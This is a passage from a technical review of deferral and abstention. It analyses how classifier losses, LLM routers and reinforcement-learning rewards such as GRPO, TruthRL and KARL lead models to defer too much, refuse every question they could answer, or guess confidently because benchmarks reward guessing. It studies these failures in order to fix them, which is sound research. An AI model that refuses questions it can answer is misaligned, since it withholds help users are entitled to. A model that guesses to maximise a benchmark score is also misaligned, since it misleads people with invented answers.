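| Linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0% |

Only the decoupled loss beat a classifier that never defers. The other losses deferred too many images, ranging from modestly too many to all of them. With 32 experts, additive cross-entropy sent 69% of the images to experts who were right at most 70% of the time, although its own classifier was right on 87%.

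The linear loss never deferred in the task with the specialist, but here it deferred everything. Its classifier scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The weak gradient can also cause this collapse, because a label that has lost nearly all its probability can hardly regain it. The experts are right 70% of the time from the start, while an untrained network can only guess. Probability probably shifted to the experts early, and the labels never regained it. Networks that learn to abstain too soon get stuck in a similar way.

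The differences between losses were much smaller with real people's answers. On CIFAR-10H, which records how human annotators labeled CIFAR-10 test photographs, the decoupled loss reached 96.2% accuracy, four others reached 95.3% to 96.0%, and the linear loss reached about 95%. All of them beat the classifier alone, which scored 89%. The classifier's main layers were already trained and frozen in this test, which limited how much a bad loss could reduce accuracy.

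The decoupled loss doesn't guarantee good deferral either. On Covertype, a dataset about forest types, the system trained with this loss scored 93.4%, while its classifier alone scored 94.1%, so the system would have done slightly better by never deferring.

### Routers that drift to the most expensive model

Routers between language models face a similar choice, but many use a simpler method. They predict how well each model would do on a question, remove the models that exceed the user's budget, and pick the remaining model with the highest predicted score. The number of labels doesn't affect such a router, so smoothing can't be why it sends nearly everything to GPT-4 when the budget allows.

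Lai and colleagues traced this drift to ties. On 94.7% of the questions in RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from eleven models, at least two models with different prices tied for the best result. A router that picks the more expensive of two tied models loses no quality, so a score based only on quality doesn't penalize the choice.

Ties alone would make a router pick the expensive model about half the time. To find out what changes that rate, Lai and colleagues added random noise to simulated scores, and the preference for expensive models stayed at 50%. They then gave a small bonus to models with better average results, and the preference rose to 79% on RouterBench. When they gave the same bonuses to models at random, the preference returned to about 50%.

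Trained routers had the same bias. Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all questions and the part that varies by question. One type of router, based on regression, preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of these choices. It did so in 98.6% when using only the average scores and in slightly under half when using only the varying part. A looser budget makes the preferred model affordable but doesn't create the preference.

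The bias remained even on the questions the routers had trained on, so unfamiliar questions can't be the main cause. When a question reveals little about which model will do better, regression pulls predictions toward each model's average, which is reasonable for predicting quality but favors the model with the highest average. Removing the averages made the routers cheaper but often made them choose models that gave worse answers.

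This drift counts as a collapse only if the user cares about cost as well as quality. Lai and colleagues' own router avoided the drift by learning to rank the cheaper model first when two models did about equally well, and the better one first otherwise. The other routers drifted because their objective had no such rule.

Language models that act as routers also tend to overspend. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, large Llama and Gemma models chose a more expensive method than the task needed in 63% to 71% of cases and one that was too cheap in only 6% to 11%. Giving gpt-oss-120b examples and the cost of each method increased its spending by about a quarter, but also raised the share of tasks solved to 78.3%.

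Not all of this token use was necessarily wasteful. Even before that change, gpt-oss-120b solved more tasks than the simple reference rule, using about 480,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved. That is well worth it for some tasks and far too much for others, and the share of choices that used too many tokens doesn't distinguish between them.

### Routers that match the majority class

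A router can also fail by never using the stronger models. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* describes routers that almost always picked the smallest of four Gemma 4 models. Reading the full text of the question didn't help. A router built by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 79.4%, compared with 79.3% for the simple routers.

In controls meant to establish the cause, routers that received random numbers instead of question features scored the same 79.3%, and so did routers trained on shuffled labels. This confirms that the smallest model's large majority is enough to produce the result, but not whether the real features contained anything useful.

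Another control gave all four models equal importance in training. The resulting router named all four, and the paper concludes that the task is learnable. But the router was right only 41.6% of the time. Averaged over the four models, it recognized 31% of the questions that belonged to each, compared with 25% for random guessing. The features therefore hold only a little information, and always naming the smallest model may still be the best policy on these questions, so the evidence doesn't establish a collapse.

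The largest model's advantage was greater on medical questions, where it answered 83.3% correctly and the smallest answered 42.9%, a gain of about 40 points. On the general instructions used for training, the gain was only 6 points. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of both kinds of question, and each use of the largest model counts as 0.2 errors. By this count, always using the largest model would give about 3 fewer errors per 100 questions than always using the smallest, and using it only for medical questions would give about 10 fewer.

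A router can usually tell from the wording that a question is medical, so it could defer selectively, and never using the larger model is a real failure on this mixture. But the routers were trained only on general instructions, which gave them little chance to learn how much a larger model helps with medicine, so a better loss might not have helped. The paper suggests a separate detector for medical and other knowledge-heavy questions, which addresses the problem more directly.

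Faulty grading can also hide the benefit of a larger model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 points when a language model judged the responses, but by 28.9 points when the chosen letters were checked against the answer key. Length limits had cut off 65% of the responses, and the judge often marked down responses that chose the right letter. A router trained on the judge's grades would underestimate the larger model's benefit and use it too rarely, even with a good loss function.

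### When one model is the right choice

The same data include a pair of models that need no router between them. One has 4 billion active parameters. The other has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, so it responds almost as quickly, taking 2.8 seconds on a typical question compared with 2.7. The judge rated the second model's answers higher on all six sets of questions. The judge was a copy of that model, which makes its ratings suspect, but the second model also scored higher when graded against answer keys, with 77% compared with 62% on MMLU and 78% compared with 59% on the medical questions.

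If only accuracy and response time matter, a router that knows just the type of question should always choose the second model. This constant policy is justified even though the first model must sometimes be right when the second is wrong. The router could do better only if it could predict which questions those are. If memory is scarce, the larger model's memory use also matters, and the best policy might change.

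A policy can also be constant within each source of questions but differ between sources. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), routers often send most questions from one source to the same model, whatever their difficulty. A low deferral rate on one source and a high rate on another can then average to a moderate rate that makes the policy look selective. This is a mistake only if the router could have predicted which questions within a source would benefit from the stronger model, so the router has to be compared with constant policies on each source separately.

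The paper also finds that routers use strong models too little on the hardest questions, but there is a good reason to use them less there. A strong model's advantage is greatest on moderately hard questions, because both models usually fail on the hardest ones. Suppose the cheap model correctly answers 40% of the moderately hard questions and 2% of the hardest, while the strong model correctly answers 85% and 7%. With a fee of 0.10, the strong model is worth using on the moderately hard questions, where it raises accuracy by 0.45, but not on the hardest, where it raises accuracy by only 0.05.

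A router that keeps the hardest questions can therefore be following the optimal rule, which depends on the gain from deferring rather than on difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes one such router, RouteLMT, which is used for translation. It predicts how much the large model would improve on the small model's translation, so a sentence that neither can translate well stays with the small model.

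## Which rewards teach language models to answer everything or refuse everything?

Developers often teach language models to reply "I don't know" through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together determine when abstaining scores better than answering. Some common choices of rewards make answering everything optimal. Others favor selective abstention in theory, but models trained on them can still refuse too much.

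### The threshold set by three rewards

Let R_c, R_a and R_w be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let p be the model's chance of being right. Answering earns p · R_c + (1 − p) · R_w on average, and abstaining always earns R_a. If a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, the model should answer when

p > (R_a − R_w) / (R_c − R_w)

This is Chow's rule with rewards in place of costs.

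| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

In the top two rows, a wrong answer is rewarded at least as much as an abstention, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Always abstaining is optimal on any set of questions if an abstention is rewarded at least as much as a correct answer. It can also be optimal at an ordinary threshold. If the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, a model with less than an even chance of being right on every question should abstain on all of them.

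### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the grading in the top row. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading scale can still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

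The incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores 0. On open questions, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some chance of answering correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds). A model that is told the threshold can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. When the threshold is hidden, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model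 scores higher.

### Scoring answers against each other

The training experiments below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of replies, often eight. Each reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative ones less likely. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

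If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an abstention can never have a positive advantage. Its reward is below the group's average when the group includes a right answer, and equal to the average otherwise. Training therefore discourages abstention on some questions and never encourages it.

When a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention is therefore above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which agrees with the threshold of one half.

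### Where the three-way reward works

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this three-way reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult. Wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstentions and wrong answers both received a reward of −1, the model answered 60.3% of questions correctly but almost never abstained.

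The benefit carried over to other questions. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, Llama was tested without any documents to consult. Its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%, so the questions it had learned to refuse were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

Teaching refusal by example was less reliable. R-Tuning relabels the questions a model can't answer with "I don't know" and trains the model to copy those labels. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama solved 83.0% before training. After R-Tuning, it refused 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Trained with the three-way reward instead, it refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

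Llama's abstention rate on CRAG rose gradually with the reward for abstaining, from 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. Wei and colleagues recommend 0 because it gave the largest margin of right over wrong answers. But that margin counts each abstention as 0, the same value as the reward they recommend. If each abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best training reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to users.

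Near-total refusal also appeared in these experiments, and in one case it was close to the right policy. Before training, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.9% of questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. After training, it abstained on about 91% of them, answered 3.6% correctly and got 5.3% wrong. Its score after training was −1.7, slightly worse than if it had refused every question.

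Inaccurate grading can also teach a model to refuse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the training answers with a simple rule-based grader, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Such graders often reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. If a grader accepts only 40% of correct answers, even a model that is always right gets credit only 40% of the time. That is below the one-half threshold at which answering earns as much as abstaining, so the grader's errors make refusing everything the most rewarded policy.

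### Where the same reward produces too many refusals

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward on 19,200 training questions from NaturalQuestions and got much less favorable results. After training with the binary reward of 1, 0 and 0, neither Llama nor Qwen abstained on any question in four question-answering sets. The table gives the NaturalQuestions results as percentages, and its last column is the average three-way reward multiplied by 100. KARL is also the name of the paper's own method.

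| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
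| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

Whether Qwen is too cautious after training on the three-way reward depends on how bad it is to leave a question unanswered. Its 83% abstention rate looks like a collapse, and its right answers fell by almost half. But it scores highest of the four Qwen models on the reward it trained on, and KARL's version is better only if each abstention loses more than about 0.14 points. On Gao and colleagues' measure, which gives zero to a model that refuses everything, KARL's version scores 51.3 and the three-way version 26.0.

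When Llama trained on batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on every question, which is a collapse by any of these measures. Its score was then 0, although the same reward had led to a score of 23.4 in another run. Every reply earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the collapse.

Small batches alone don't explain the collapse, since Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64. Two other differences between the studies might matter. They trained on different questions, and Wei and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Gao and colleagues had theirs answer directly, in at most 64 tokens (word fragments).

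### How wrong answers push a model toward refusal

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled eight replies per question and looked at the groups that could affect abstention. Most contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, an abstention always has a positive advantage if it earns more than a wrong answer.

Suppose a group has one abstention and seven wrong answers. The abstention's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Lowering the abstention reward from 0 to −0.9 leaves both advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. Lowering the reward therefore moves the threshold for abstaining on questions the model sometimes gets right, but doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining on questions it always gets wrong.

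That push toward refusing is correct for questions the model will never be able to answer. But early in training, it could still learn to answer some of the questions it gets wrong. The binary reward raised Llama's right answers from 38.7% to 56.3%, and at most 6 points of that gain came from questions it used to refuse, so most of it came from questions it used to get wrong. If the model learns a general habit of refusing before it learns those answers, it samples fewer right answers for training to reinforce. Image classifiers that abstain before they have learned the classes get stuck in a similar way.

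A

 model that always answers is just as hard to change. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with only the binary reward, then switched to a reward that gave +1 for abstaining whenever none of the sampled answers was right. The model still never abstained, and 44.5% of its answers were wrong. GRPO can reinforce only the replies it samples, and the model no longer produced any abstentions. If its chance of abstaining were one in a million per reply, it would probably never abstain in the 153,600 replies of a full pass through the training questions.

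### Building up knowledge before caution

KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. If the group contains a right answer, KARL gives right answers +1, and wrong answers and abstentions −1. If it doesn't, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

In the first stage, half the questions use the new reward and half use the binary one. On the binary half, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have zero advantages, so they can't push the model toward refusal. The half with the new reward keeps some abstentions in the samples. The second stage uses the new reward for every question and turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions.

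The new reward also has a lower threshold for answering than the three-way one. Suppose the other seven replies in a group of eight all attempt an answer. An abstention then earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering has the higher expected reward once p exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which happens at about p = 0.2. This lower threshold could explain some of the reduction in refusals, but an ablation suggests that most of it came from protecting the early phase of training. With the new reward but no binary questions in the first stage, Llama still abstained on 50.0% of questions and got 36.0% right, close to its results with the three-way reward.

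KARL has several costs:

- It gives up much of the accuracy that the binary reward achieves, with 42.7% right answers for Llama instead of 56.3%.
- It needs enough samples per question. With four instead of eight, right answers fell to 32.2% and abstentions rose to 56.8%, partly because a group of four more often contains no right answer by chance.
- It needs hard training questions. When the original model could already answer about 90% of them, the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and was wrong on 51.0%.
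- Someone has to choose when to switch stages. As the first stage grew from none of the training to all of it, the final abstention rate fell from 50.0% to 18.0%.

### A reward that varies with difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (*TIAR*, 2026) objected that the three-way reward scores every abstention the same. They estimate a question's difficulty from p̂, the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct, and set the ideal abstention reward at 1 − 2p̂. This reward is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

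This doesn't move the threshold. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the varying reward is higher exactly when p is below one half. But it doubles the difference in average reward between answering and abstaining, so training pushes harder toward abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones.

Using the varying reward directly in GRPO reduced the advantage of the rare right answers on hard questions, because a higher reward for abstentions raises the group's average. In a test, accuracy fell by 0.76 points, while the F1 score for abstention, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose by only 0.15. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the ordinary three-way reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of abstentions only.

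The measured benefit is small. TIAR had a better abstention F1 than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. Both accuracy and F1 dropped when they multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, but not when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 1. That could mean the method is fragile or that results vary a lot between runs. The estimate of difficulty is also rough, since it comes from at most eight replies, and fewer when some abstain.

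TIAR doesn't address the problem KARL was designed to solve. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, which could make early refusal worse. The reported experiments didn't produce total refusal, but they used 656 training questions and ran for only 20 steps.

### Leaving the decision until after training

Another option is to keep abstention out of the rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model always answer and also state a confidence, c. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is highest when c equals the model's actual chance of being right. Whoever deploys the model can then withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold chosen after training, as with an ordinary classifier.

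Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply an abstention threshold while the model is still reasoning. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, so the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below r. They train a small separate network to estimate that chance from the model's internal state, and stop the model as soon as the estimate falls below r. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

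### How recent models do when errors cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. Each right answer scored 1, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1, with totals scaled to run from −100 to 100. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

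None of the models came close to refusing every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the most correct answers at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. These models erred mainly by answering too often, which ordinary benchmarks reward.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, later listed GPT-6 Astra first on the original version with 44. An October revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that version with 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of them wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Much of its lead therefore comes from knowing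 more, not from abstaining whenever it doesn't know.

The test's *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include abstentions and partly right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. On the earlier leaderboard, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that refuses everything would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is evidence of good judgment only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

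## Why can training end in total refusal when the scoring rule is right?

A model can end up refusing everything even when the scoring rule sets the right threshold for abstaining, as happened in one of Gao and colleagues' runs with Llama. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a penalty for drifting from the original model may not prevent this. As the model stops answering, the penalty and the rewards both have less effect on training, and the model gets stuck refusing.

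### How both forces on the gate vanish

The *gate* is the part of the model's policy that decides between answering and abstaining. It computes a score, v, and the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A score of 0 gives an even chance of answering, and a score of 2 gives 88%. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

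m = q − λ · (1 − q)

This is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 when λ is 4.5.

The expected reward is σ(v) · m, so its slope with respect to v is σ′(v) · m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)). This slope is small when the model nearly always answers or nearly always abstains, because training compares answers with abstentions and then has few examples of one of them.

The penalty for drifting is a weight, β, times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the gate's original score was v₀, and π and π₀ are the new and original chances of answering, the divergence is

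KL = π · log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) · log((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))

Its slope with respect to π is log(π/(1 − π)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀)). The first of these terms equals v and the second equals v₀, so the slope is v − v₀. Multiplying by σ′(v), the slope of π with respect to v, gives the penalty's slope with respect to v. The total force on the gate is therefore

σ′(v) · [m − β · (v − v₀)]

and σ′(v) multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the original model.

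Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 0.9 chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. With λ at 4.5, answering earns an expected 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, which averages to −1.475. The table shows the forces on a gate that treats all questions alike, for an original score of 2 and a β of 0.01.

| Gate score v | Chance of answering | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
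|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | −0.155 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | −0.0098 | +0.00047 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | −0.000067 | +0.0000054 |

Even at a score of −10, the pull back toward answering is only 8% as strong as the push toward refusing. The two would balance at a score of −145.5, where the model answers about one question in 10⁶³.

A somewhat larger β wouldn't solve the problem, because the divergence between total refusal and the original policy is finite. In this example it is 2.13, so with a β of 0.01, refusing everything incurs a penalty of 0.02 and avoids an average loss of 1.30. The penalty would be larger only if β were above 0.61, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

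Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would help somewhat. The slope of the swapped divergence is σ(v) − σ(v₀), which approaches −0.88 as the gate closes, so the penalty keeps pulling the gate open. In the example, the model would keep answering about 0.6% of questions, which is far too few but would still give training some information. A bonus for random behavior, another common way to keep a model from settling too early, has the same vanishing factor as the usual KL penalty.

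### Three conditions for collapse

In Che and colleagues' model, this kind of collapse happens only under three conditions:

- Answering every question loses score on average.
- All the questions share a gate with a bounded input.
- Abstaining is an action the model can take during training.

The average chance of being right in the example is 0.55, well below the threshold of 0.82, so answering everything scores worse than refusing everything. With λ at 1, the threshold would be 0.5 and answering everything would score better. The model didn't collapse at that penalty in Che and colleagues' simulations of the same mixture. Harsher penalties make collapse possible for more accurate models. With λ at 9, even a model that is right on 89% of its training questions scores worse by answering them all than by refusing them all.

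A shared gate lets hard questions affect easy ones. Suppose the gate's score is v = a + b · z, where z is a signal between 0 and 1 for how hard the question looks, and a and b are the same for every question. At the start, easy questions push a up in proportion to 0.45, and hard ones push it down in proportion to 3.4. So a falls, and the model answers fewer questions of both kinds. It could still separate them by changing b, but the gradient for b also contains σ′(v), which shrinks as the gate closes, so b changes more and more slowly. Because z stays between 0 and 1, b has to become large before the model starts answering easy questions again.

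If every question had a separate gate, each gate's score would settle at v₀ + m/β, where the two forces on it balance. This score would be 47 for the easy questions and −338 for the hard ones, so the model would answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Only questions with a chance of being right between about 0.8145 and 0.8182 would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The forces on a closed gate would still vanish, but gates would close only on questions the model should refuse.

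The third condition matters because an abstention earns 0 whether or not the model would have answered correctly. Once the model refuses nearly every question, training provides almost no information about which ones it could have gotten right.

The resulting plateau can be very long, but it isn't necessarily permanent. Among the few questions the model still answers, the share of easy ones slowly rises. In one simulation, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of training time, but refusal remained the model's most likely action on every question until some time between 30,000 and 50,000 units. With either a better or a worse signal of difficulty, refusal lasted more than ten million units. When the signal was unbounded, the model recovered the best policy by about 10,000 units.

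### Why the average reward keeps rising

In the example, the model earns an average reward of −1.30 before training, and it would earn 0 by refusing everything. Its average reward therefore rises as it stops answering.

Once the gate is nearly closed, σ′(v) nearly equals the chance of answering. If we ignore the small effect of the KL penalty, the chance of answering after t units of training is then about 1/(1.475 · t). The average reward is about −1/t, which is −0.01 after 100 units and −0.001 after 1,000. In Che and colleagues' simulation, where the model also has an imperfect signal of difficulty, the average rewards at those points were −0.0071 and −0.0005.

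On a chart, this looks like fast improvement followed by convergence. Yet a policy that answered only the easy questions would earn +0.225.

### How group normalization changes the penalty

So far, the push from the reward has depended on the size of λ. GRPO can remove that dependence by dividing by the standard deviation, just as this division cancelled the size of the abstention reward in groups with one abstention and seven wrong answers.

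Suppose the gate is nearly closed and a group of eight replies contains one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is wrong and λ is 4.5, the group's average reward is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 1.49. The answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.5625)/1.49, or −2.65. The advantage is also −2.65 when λ is 1 or 9. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65.

The average push toward answering is therefore proportional to q − (1 − q), which changes sign at q = 0.5. Training has the same effect as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose, so the threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.5. On a question with a 0.7 chance of a right answer, answering loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO pushes the model to answer more often.

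This happens only when answers are rare. When they are common, the chosen penalty still determines whether training raises or lowers the answer rate, and for that question training lowers it. If the question had its own gate, the two effects would balance at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size. For questions between the two thresholds, the group size would then determine how often the model abstains, and the penalty would have little effect.

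Normalization may also prevent some total collapses. The average chance of being right in the example is 0.55, so by this formula a nearly closed shared gate would be pushed slightly toward answering. If the average were below 0.5, the push would still be toward refusal. Until answers become rare, normalization also speeds up the collapse, with the average loss shrinking like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

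Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small gate on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, without changing the model's parameters. Once answers were rare, the size of the penalty did not affect the push. The answer rate at which this began fell by a factor of 3.79 when they increased the group size from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

Replacing uninformative groups doesn't help. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so all their advantages are zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones. Che and colleagues proved that this leaves the expected push per sampled reply unchanged, so the model moves just as far toward refusal for the same number of sampled replies.

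### The collapse in real language models

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer. On 80% of the questions, the model could answer correctly only 15% to 35% of the time. On the other 20%, it could do so at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal that ended the reply, so the researchers could read the exact chance of answering from the model's output. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain the results.

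The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the model's median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it averaged 94% to 97% correct at every checkpoint, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer. For the main comparison, they kept only the 432 to 461 questions per run on which they could be 95% confident that the model's accuracy was above the threshold at every checkpoint.

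Three control runs used the same questions and random draws as the main runs but ignored the rewards on hard questions, while keeping the KL penalty on them. In all three, the median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones in the main runs, as the theory predicts. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

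Che and colleagues also made a single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which was more cautious from the start and answered only 51% of the easy questions when it had the option to abstain. Its median chance of answering collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. The median returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still often refused questions it could answer. The control run reached a median of 0.93 within ten updates and never collapsed.

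These experiments show that a model can end up refusing every question even when it can answer correctly, but they don't show how common this is in practice. Both models belong to one family, all the questions were short, and the researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose. The forced choice of first token is also artificial, since chatbots can refuse in many ways. The proofs don't cover a standard language model, where the same parameters produce both answers and refusals, so the evidence that such models collapse comes from the experiments.

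### Evidence from other experiments

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, came closest to replicating the result independently. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K school math problems and let it write "I don't know" in place of an answer, with no special first token. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of its attempts, so answering every question would lose points on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

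| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at most 1% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.9, answering everything lost points at first, but the model kept answering. Within 40 updates, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75%, and from then on answering gained points. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other before the model stopped answering. Whether a model collapses can therefore depend on how quickly it improves, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that protecting the early phase of training reduced refusals.

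Bottman and Oblomkov also found signs of a shared gate in a logic task, where a model judges whether a statement follows from a set of facts. They calculated how far training on one kind of problem would move the model's verdicts on the other kind, for which the opposite verdict is correct. Before reinforcement learning, the effect was about as large as on problems of the same kind (a ratio of 1.03). Early training therefore shifts all the verdicts together, much as changing a single shared number would. This task didn't involve abstaining, but the same mechanism could spread refusals from hard questions to easy ones.

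They mention two other papers with related results. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reported temporary excessive abstention under one penalty and total refusal under a harsher one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also traced a collapse onto a safe fallback to vanishing gradients.

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL models didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest this was because answering every training question didn't lose them points overall. Those models lost 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering everything would lose points overall only if they were right less than half the time. Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG test questions it answered. On NaturalQuestions, where one of Gao and colleagues' runs ended in total refusal, it was right on 41%. These figures fit the explanation, but Gao and colleagues' other run with the same rewards still answered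 46% of the questions, so collapse is possible but not certain when answering everything loses points.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the TruthRL method to three models and tested them on three sets of factual questions. None of the models refused everything, and coverage ranged from 19% to 92%. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the threshold for answering from 0.25 to 0.75, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. Group normalization may be part of the reason, because the size of the reward cancels out whenever a group has one answer and the rest are abstentions.

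### Training a confidence report instead

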